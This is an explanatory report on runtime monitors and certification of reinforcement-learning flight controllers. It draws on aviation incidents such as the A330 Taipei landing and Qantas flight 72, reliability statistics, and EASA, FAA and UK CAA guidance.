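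Control passed to the second computer and then to the third. The channels in those computers were also far apart in time and were subject to the same pedal movements and the same change of rule, so their comparators tripped too. A failed part would normally affect only one computer, but these conditions affected all three.

No computer hardware appears to have failed. A workshop found no fault in the first computer, and its internal test record indicated a problem in the comparison between the channels. Both channels were working correctly, but slightly different timing led to a false disagreement between them. The same cause produced this disagreement in three computers.

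Losing the computers was more dangerous than the disagreement that shut them down. The pilots could still move all the main control surfaces, because the aircraft reverted to direct law, a simpler mode. But the ground spoilers need at least one primary computer, automatic braking needs at least two, and the thrust reversers need a signal from the first or third. All three were unavailable on a wet runway.

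About five seconds passed between the captain's question about the brakes and full manual braking. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 360 metres in that time. The aircraft stopped with 30 feet of runway left, but the investigators calculated that an aircraft in this condition should have stopped with 172 feet left. They concluded that a longer landing or a worse surface could have caused an overrun even if the pilots had applied full braking as soon as they noticed the failure.

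Airbus found no other case of all three computers failing at touchdown in 8.7 million flights, totalling 44.3 million hours, by A330s and A340s with the same kind of rudder control. The fix took years to reach some aircraft. *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0208* (2025), issued by the European aviation regulator, EASA, ordered new flight-computer software for listed A330-941s, a newer version than the aircraft at Taipei. The directive took effect on 8 October 2025 and gave operators twelve months to comply. EASA attributed the fault to "undue triggering" of the comparison.

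### Making channels agree on their inputs

The landing also started an argument about what kind of failure had occurred. In *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, Daniels (2022) identifies the cause as the Byzantine Generals Problem, described by Leslie Lamport in 1982. The problem arises when parts of a system receive different versions of the same information and cannot agree on what to do.

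In Lamport's solution, every computer sends the others what it received. After enough exchanges, all the working computers settle on the same value, even if a faulty one sends different values to different computers. The basic version needs at least four computers to tolerate one faulty one. Daniels argues that Lamport's solution would have prevented the Taipei failure.

The label is debatable, since no part of the A330 seems to have sent false data. Its channels read the moving pedals at different times. But making the channels agree on their inputs would address that problem too, as long as both also switched to the ground rule in the same control cycle.

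In *A real-world Byzantine failure*, a mailing-list post, Honeywell engineer Driscoll (2021) wrote that fixes of the kind recommended after the incident would make a repeat less likely but leave the underlying problem in place. He gave no measurement to support this, and his post predates the software that EASA ordered in 2025, so it can't show whether that software is adequate.

Driscoll wrote that the Boeing 777 cockpit system, which he and his colleagues designed, has complete protection against Byzantine failures, but that the flight-control system uses a method that is harder to prove correct. The flight-control system's designers discovered the problem late, when the data network no longer had enough spare capacity for the complete exchange that full protection requires.

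Such failures have occurred in airline service before. According to RVS's summary of a 2003 paper by Driscoll and three co-authors, a series of incidents almost led to the grounding of a major fly-by-wire airliner type.

### The AFTI/F-16, where each computer rejected the others

A similar false disagreement occurred in the 1980s on the Advanced Fighter Technology Integration (AFTI) F-16, a research aircraft with three digital flight computers and an analogue backup. The computers ran on separate clocks. On the aircraft's 44th test flight, timing differences combined with sensor noise, and each computer classified the other two as failed, although none had a hardware fault.

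The designers had not expected two computers to fail at the same time, so the system did not select the analogue backup. The pilot flew home on a single digital computer. Dale Mackall, a NASA engineer, described the flight in a 1988 report and concluded that design oversights had caused more serious trouble in the programme than hardware failures or programming errors.

A majority vote among three computers can fail even when each computer is nearly right. If they command 2, 4 and 6 degrees and the threshold for disagreement is 1.5 degrees, no two agree, so there is no majority. Selecting the middle value would still give a usable command of 4 degrees, because this method doesn't require identifying which computer has failed. For a learned controller, it would be safer to keep selecting a usable command while a slower process identifies the fault, provided that the values between two good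 commands are also safe.

The flight also shows that a working backup is useless if the switching logic never activates it. In a Simplex system, engineers would have to test the switch with every combination of outputs the comparators could produce, including those that seem impossible.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began sending incorrect values. Two minutes later, the flight computers pitched the aircraft nose-down, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

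The other two units were working correctly. The important errors were brief spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. FlightGlobal explains how the computers handled such data:

1. They compared the values from all three units.
2. If the values deviated significantly, they stored the latest valid one and used it for 1.2 seconds.
3. After 1.2 seconds, they returned to the current data.

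A single short spike would end before the 1.2-second waiting period was over. On this flight, another spike arrived just after that period, and the computers accepted it as valid.

Comparing the flight computers' outputs would not have caught this failure, because computers that accept the same erroneous spike in their input produce matching outputs.

It was also a false intervention by an envelope monitor. The spike made the aircraft appear close to a stall when it was not, and the stall-prevention functions responded correctly to that false state by commanding the nose down.

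The check had worked well for years. An interim ATSB report identified two other occasions when an air-data unit behaved similarly without causing an upset. The comparison may have caught the spikes in those cases, or they may have come at harmless times. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, a blog post, quotes the investigators' finding that the QF72 pitch-down was the only known event of its kind in over 28 million flight hours. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

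The weakness came from the design process rather than a random coding error. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* lists the finding that Airbus had not fully considered frequent spikes when it assessed safety in the early 1990s. Independent programmers working from that assessment could all have left out the same case.

### Applying these cases to learned controllers

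A shared reading of the pedals would have reduced the disagreement between healthy channels on the A330 at Taipei, but the computers on the Qantas A330 shared a reading that was wrong. If engineers give two policies a single agreed value, they therefore also need an independent test of that value. For angle of attack, they could compare the sensor with an estimate based on speed, weight and acceleration, since an aircraft in steady flight can't have the high angle that the spikes indicated.

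Small timing differences could be a greater problem for learned policies than for conventional controllers. Suppose a policy banks 30 degrees left when an intruder is slightly to the right of dead ahead, and 30 degrees right when the intruder is slightly to the left. Two identical copies that read the intruder's position 20 milliseconds apart could place it on different sides, and their commands would then differ by 60 degrees. The A330's rule changed only at touchdown, but a policy could cross a boundary like this in any close encounter. Tests in smooth flight would underestimate the rate of false disagreements, so engineers need to vary the timing between the copies in simulations that include these boundaries.

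A brief sensor error can also affect a policy for longer if the policy uses past observations. The interceptor drone's policy receives three snapshots spanning a second, so a bad reading that lasts one control step could reach it three times. A filter needs to remove the error from the current reading before that reading is stored. Testing each sensor separately wouldn't show how the policy reacts to the repeated error, so engineers would have to inject spikes while running the complete controller.

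At Taipei, shutting down a suspect computer also disabled spoilers, reversers and automatic brakes, which were unrelated to the rudder disagreement. If a learned controller performs several functions, the monitor should disable only the suspect function after an alarm, or the backup should provide all the functions the aircraft needs at that moment.

### What the numbers can support

The table gives the range of true rates that is consistent with each record at 95% confidence, assuming that conditions stay the same.

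| Record | Exposure | Events | Consistent true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS test recoveries | 1,670 recoveries | No failures | Up to 1 in 560 |
| X-62A test flights | 21 flights | No pilot takeovers | Up to about 1 in 7 |
| Loss of three A330 or A340 computers at touchdown | 44.3 million hours | 1 | 1 in 8 million to 1 in 1.7 billion hours |
| A330 or A340 pitch-down caused by data spikes | 28 million hours | 1 | 1 in 5 million to 1 in 1.1 billion hours |

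The airliner records are large enough to show that these failures are rare, but not to establish a rate near 10⁻⁹ per hour. They also cover only particular conventional software on particular aircraft. Thousands of safe landings with one control law are little help in estimating how often two policies would disagree. The X-62A record covers learned agents, but it is tiny, and the aircraft had two pilots ready to intervene. Without them, the programme would probably have had to test more cautiously or accept a higher risk of losing the aircraft.

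Selective publication makes the evidence harder to weigh. An aircraft that pitches down and injures passengers leads to a public investigation, while a comparator that correctly rejects a bad sensor may leave only a maintenance message. Civil records therefore overrepresent dramatic comparator failures relative to correct catches. Military programmes have the opposite bias, since officials readily announce saved pilots and flights without takeovers but can classify the rest.

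A long period without trouble doesn't prove that a check is sound. The A330's angle-of-attack algorithm dates from the early 1990s, and its vulnerability to spikes 1.2 seconds apart had no known serious effect until 2008.

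## What aviation regulators and standards require

Neither testing nor service records can demonstrate a failure rate near 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so certification also depends on how engineers designed and built a system. The general safety rules apply to everything on an aircraft, including a learned controller, but neither European nor US regulators have adopted a rule for certifying a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning.

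Only rules bind every applicant. Industry standards gain legal weight when a regulator accepts them as a way to comply with the rules. Draft guidance can bind a single project if the regulator writes it into that project's conditions, but researchers' proposals have no legal force.

### Severity and assurance levels

Engineers list the ways each function could fail and classify each failure by its worst effect. For large aeroplanes, the usual scale is:

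| Worst effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D |
| None | no limit | E |

The assurance level determines how much evidence engineers need to show that they built a part correctly. It is not a failure rate. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives for Level A, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D.

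Many of these objectives are poorly suited to neural networks. At Level A, engineers must trace the code to requirements and run tests that exercise every decision in it. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, so a handful of tests can exercise all of it. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, and engineers cannot trace the value of an individual weight to a requirement.

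### How much credit a monitor can earn

ARP4754, the guidelines for developing aircraft systems, allows a system's architecture to reduce how rigorously engineers must develop individual parts. If a catastrophic failure requires errors in two independent parts, engineers can develop one to Level A and the other to a level as low as C, or both to Level B. For a hazardous failure, they can develop one to Level B and the other to Level D, or both to Level C.

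When a monitor supervises a learned controller, the natural choice is to develop the monitor, switch and backup to Level A and the learned policy to Level C. This relaxes the requirements on the policy, but Level C still includes 62 of the 71 objectives. A Simplex design can therefore be sound in theory and still have no accepted way to certify its learned part.

The lower level also depends on how much harm the policy's errors can cause when the monitor works. If the backup's recovery is violent enough to seriously injure passengers, the policy's error is hazardous even though the aircraft survives, and Level C is no longer enough. A gentler backup makes the policy easier to certify, but it needs more height or distance to recover, so the monitor has to intervene earlier.

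Applicants can claim certification credit for a system's architecture only if its components are independent. Two copies of one policy would earn no credit against learning errors, since both would contain the same errors. It would also be hard to argue that two policies are independent if they were trained separately in the same simulator.

Certification doesn't normally assign a probability to software errors, but a rough calculation shows how reliable a monitor and its backup would have to be. Suppose a policy would destroy the aircraft once every 1,000 hours without help. To reduce that rate to 10⁻⁹ per hour, the monitor and backup together could fail in only one rescue in a million. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million recoveries without a failure. The 1,670 test recoveries by Auto GCAS can at best show a failure rate below about one in 560.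 That would be enough only if the policy needed rescuing less than once in 1.8 million hours.

A monitor that rarely has to act can also fail without anyone noticing. Since 2024, the US rule for transport aeroplanes has set limits on hidden failures that could combine with one other failure to cause a catastrophe. The combined probability of such hidden failures must not exceed one in 1,000. If a monitor's electronics fail once in 100,000 hours, engineers would need to test them at least every 100 hours to meet this limit. A self-test before each flight would easily meet it.

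Under the same rule, once the hidden failure has happened, the risk of catastrophe from a further single failure must be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The rule applies to failures, not design errors, which engineers handle through assurance levels. But if regulators treated a policy's mistakes as failures, the policy could make a catastrophic mistake at most once in about 100,000 hours without a monitor. The policy in the example above would exceed that limit by a factor of 100.

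### ASTM F3269 and runtime assurance

ASTM International's standard F3269 deals directly with runtime assurance. ASTM first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. In the 2021 edition, ASTM widened the title to aircraft systems, but the committee still wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft.

In F3269, the "complex function" is the part that conventional methods can't fully assure, such as a learned controller. Designers surround it with a component that manages the inputs, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The standard covers how to choose the safe boundaries and how to determine which hazards the arrangement addresses. The runtime-assurance components must meet the assurance level that the aircraft's safety assessment assigns to them.

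F3269 gives engineers an accepted vocabulary and design requirements for a Simplex system, but it doesn't replace the safety assessment. If that assessment follows ARP4754 and the failure is catastrophic, the Level C minimum for the learned part still applies. A small drone over empty land may have no catastrophic failures, so F3269 is easier to use on such a drone than on an airliner.

The input manager matters because of failures like that of Qantas flight 72, where the flight computers accepted a false angle of attack. Even a monitor built to Level A would make this mistake if it received the same value. Engineers therefore have to include the sensors in the safety assessment. A sensor that feeds both the policy and the monitor also weakens the claim that the two are independent.

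### Checking the operational design domain

Regulators also expect engineers to declare the conditions in which a learned component is fit to operate. European guidance uses two descriptions, an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain for the learned part. To build a monitor from the operational design domain, engineers have to choose measurable conditions, set a limit for each and decide what happens when the aircraft reaches a limit.

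Separate limits on each measurement aren't enough. Suppose a drone stalls at 12 m/s in straight and level flight, and its controller was trained at speeds of 15 to 30 m/s and bank angles up to 60 degrees. In a level turn at 60 degrees of bank, the wings must produce twice the lift, which raises the stall speed to about 17 m/s. At 15 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the drone is within both limits but can't hold the turn without stalling. The monitor needs a bank limit that depends on speed, which is about 50 degrees at 15 m/s.

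Some conditions are hard to measure. A monitor can't enforce "no ice on the wings" without an ice detector. Engineers could instead exclude flight through subfreezing clouds, but the monitor would then intervene unnecessarily whenever such a cloud produced no ice.

EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* examines a neural network that detects other aircraft in camera images, and includes unfamiliar inputs in the safety assessment. Unfamiliar images are harder to define than unfamiliar altitudes or speeds, because no short list of limits separates them from familiar images. Policies that take a few dozen flight measurements as input are easier to monitor in this respect.

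In reinforcement learning, the simulator's settings record the range of winds and starting positions exactly, but the policy's actions determine which states it reaches after that. As a policy learns to avoid stalls, for example, it collects less and less new data near them. Engineers therefore need to record the states visited late in training, because the starting conditions alone could make the tested domain look larger than it was.

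### Europe's guidance up to 2025

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) scales its expectations by how critical a system is and how much authority it has. In a discussion paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision |
| 1 | Assists a person who makes the decisions |
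| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time |

A learned flight controller would probably belong at Level 2 if a pilot supervises it, and at Level 3 if it runs on a drone that flies itself. A pilot can't review fifty commands a second, so at Level 2 the pilot would have to watch how the aircraft flies and take over when necessary. A pilot would respond more slowly than an automatic monitor, and perhaps too slowly near the ground.

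In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI. The paper covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, with objectives for safety assessment, development, human factors and the mitigation of remaining risk. EASA describes these objectives as usable but not definitive. It can refer to them in a Certification Review Item, which records how a particular project will deal with a certification issue. Parts of the guidance can therefore become requirements for a project before they become general rules.

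EASA published the first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised learning (from examples with known answers) and unsupervised learning (from data without answers). According to Unmanned Airspace, EASA left reinforcement learning for a later extension. Even if EASA adopted the proposal unchanged, developers of learned flight controllers would not have a complete set of requirements.

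The proposal is part of EASA's rulemaking task RMT.0742. According to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the task aims to meet the AI Act's requirements and to enable the use of AI in specific areas of aviation. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general framework to those areas. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September 2026 that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

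### Reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03

On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. According to its announcement (EASA, 2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3. Comments were due by 12 August. EASA still called it a proposed issue in September, so it remains draft guidance.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post published the day after the release, summarises the foreword and introduction of the 239-page draft. It is a secondary account, so applicants should rely on EASA's own wording for details. Three of the ideas it describes are relevant to runtime monitoring.

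Independent oversight at Level 3 can be remote or delegated. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces that person. It resembles a runtime monitor but could cover a wider range of problems. A monitor that protects a minimum height needs only a model of the aircraft and a terrain map, whereas a human supervisor would also notice that the aircraft was heading for the wrong airport. If engineers used another neural network for such judgements, they would have to verify that network too.

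Remote oversight suits slow problems, such as a gradual loss of navigation accuracy, better than a sudden dive, because the remote pilot needs enough warning to act. If a pilot needs 10 seconds to read an alert, understand the situation and respond, an aircraft descending at 50 m/s loses 500 metres in that time. It then needs another 128 metres to stop descending, as in the earlier pull-up example. To keep it from dropping below the 150-metre floor, the alert would have to come at 778 metres, compared with 328 metres for the automatic backup.

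In the draft, the operational design domain also partly substitutes for tracing behaviour to requirements. Even if engineers cannot explain an output, they can show that it occurred in conditions they had declared and tested the system for. This is weaker evidence than a check on the output, so designers of a critical function would have good reason to do both.

Finally, the draft would allow a reduction of one assurance level for a system with a net safety benefit, subject to a minimum level and a decision by an EASA governance board. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, so it would offer little help to a policy that directly controls an airliner's elevators, even if that policy saved more aircraft than it endangered.

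For AI tools that approved organisations use on the ground, EASA says that full, independent verification of the outputs may make it unnecessary to qualify the tool itself. For example, a learned program that proposes flight routes a day in advance might not need qualification if trusted software fully checked every route. EASA does not extend this relief to systems that fly the aircraft, and a runtime monitor seldom verifies an output fully. It may check that a command keeps the aircraft above a minimum height, but not whether the command is a good one.

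### Conditions for individual projects

Regulators can certify unusual technology before general rules exist by writing special conditions for it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority takes this approach to machine learning in *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*. It considers paragraphs 23.2500 and 23.2510 of the existing rules for small aeroplanes inadequate for such systems. The first sets general requirements for equipment, and the second links the severity of a failure to its permitted probability.

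The special condition draws on the four-part framework in EASA's concept papers. The UK CAA describes the parts as an analysis of the application, assurance of the learning process, explainability and mitigation of remaining risk. Runtime monitoring fits most naturally into the last part, because it limits the harm from errors that remain after the learning process. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), starts from the same four parts, so researchers are already building development methods on the framework while its legal status is unsettled.

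Working project by project lets regulators gain experience before they commit to general rules. But it gives applicants less certainty, because a condition written for a network that recognises runways may not suit a policy that moves the rudder.

### The FAA and the ARP6983 standard

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) favours working within existing certification processes, starting with lower-risk uses and drawing on industry standards. The roadmap is a plan and doesn't bind applicants. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The Cessna Citation controller that kept adapting in flight is learning AI, so the FAA would also need a way to oversee its changes after approval.

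Committees from SAE International and the European body EUROCAE are jointly writing the most important industry standard in preparation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In 2021, the committees published a statement of concerns about the problems AI poses for existing standards. In June 2026, workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of 2026 as the standard's planned publication date (*AI-based Tooling*, 2026).

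The first version of ARP6983 covers only models that engineers train by supervised learning and freeze before use. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is frozen before use, but it falls outside the standard because it isn't trained by supervised learning. The network in a Safety Net could meet both conditions, since it learned its advice from a finished table.

Engineers would still need an independent check on a policy's actions if they tried to bring it within the standard for supervised learning by training a second network to copy it. They could record the policy's actions in millions of simulated states, train the second network to reproduce them, and measure how accurately it did so. But the standard assumes that someone can justify the answers in the training data, and here those answers are the policy's own actions. If the policy has learned to dive under an intruder, a perfect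 copy will do the same.

### Proposals for assuring reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, engineers can check whether the training examples are correct and representative before training starts. A reinforcement-learning program produces its own examples, so the evidence has to cover the simulator, the reward and how the program explores, as well as the finished policy.

Researchers have proposed grading reinforcement-learning applications in aviation by how critical the function is and how much autonomy the learned system has. A program that suggests maintenance dates could then require different evidence from one that controls an aircraft's elevator. A program can rate high on one measure and low on the other, such as one that acts without human review on a trivial task or one that only advises on a critical task. Output checks would matter most where both measures are high and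 no person has time to catch a mistake. Redundant policies could add protection there, but only if engineers showed that the policies fail in different situations.

Another approach is to organise the evidence into a structured safety argument. AMLAS, developed at the University of York, guides engineers through this process for components trained by supervised learning. Researchers have adapted it to reinforcement learning and made it iterative, so that engineers can revise earlier steps if they find a problem later. Their worked example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision, and this does not demonstrate that the method can support the certification of an aircraft.

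In the earlier pull-up example, this type of argument might start with the claim that the aircraft stays above 150 metres. That claim would need several supporting claims, each with its own evidence.

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Repeat after retraining the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's rule keeps the aircraft above the floor if the model is right | Mathematical proof | No |
| The flight software implements the rule | Formal verification and tests | No |
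| The pull-up achieves at least 9.8 m/s² | Flight tests | No |
| Altimeter errors stay within the allowed margin | Sensor tests and service records | No |
| The policy needs rescuing no more often than the safety assessment assumes | Simulation, then flight records | Yes |

If flight tests then showed a weaker pull-up, the engineers would have to raise the switching height. The policy would trigger the monitor more often, so they would also have to repeat the simulations behind the last claim. If takeovers had become too frequent, they could retrain the policy to descend less steeply.

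The last claim also needs checking after the aircraft enters service. EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect falling performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Applicants with a monitored policy could do much of this by recording takeovers. If the safety assessment correctly assumed an average of one takeover per 10,000 hours, the fleet would have less than a 1% chance of recording five or more in its first 10,000 hours. Five takeovers in that time would therefore give engineers good reason to doubt the assumption, even if the backup recovered the aircraft each time.
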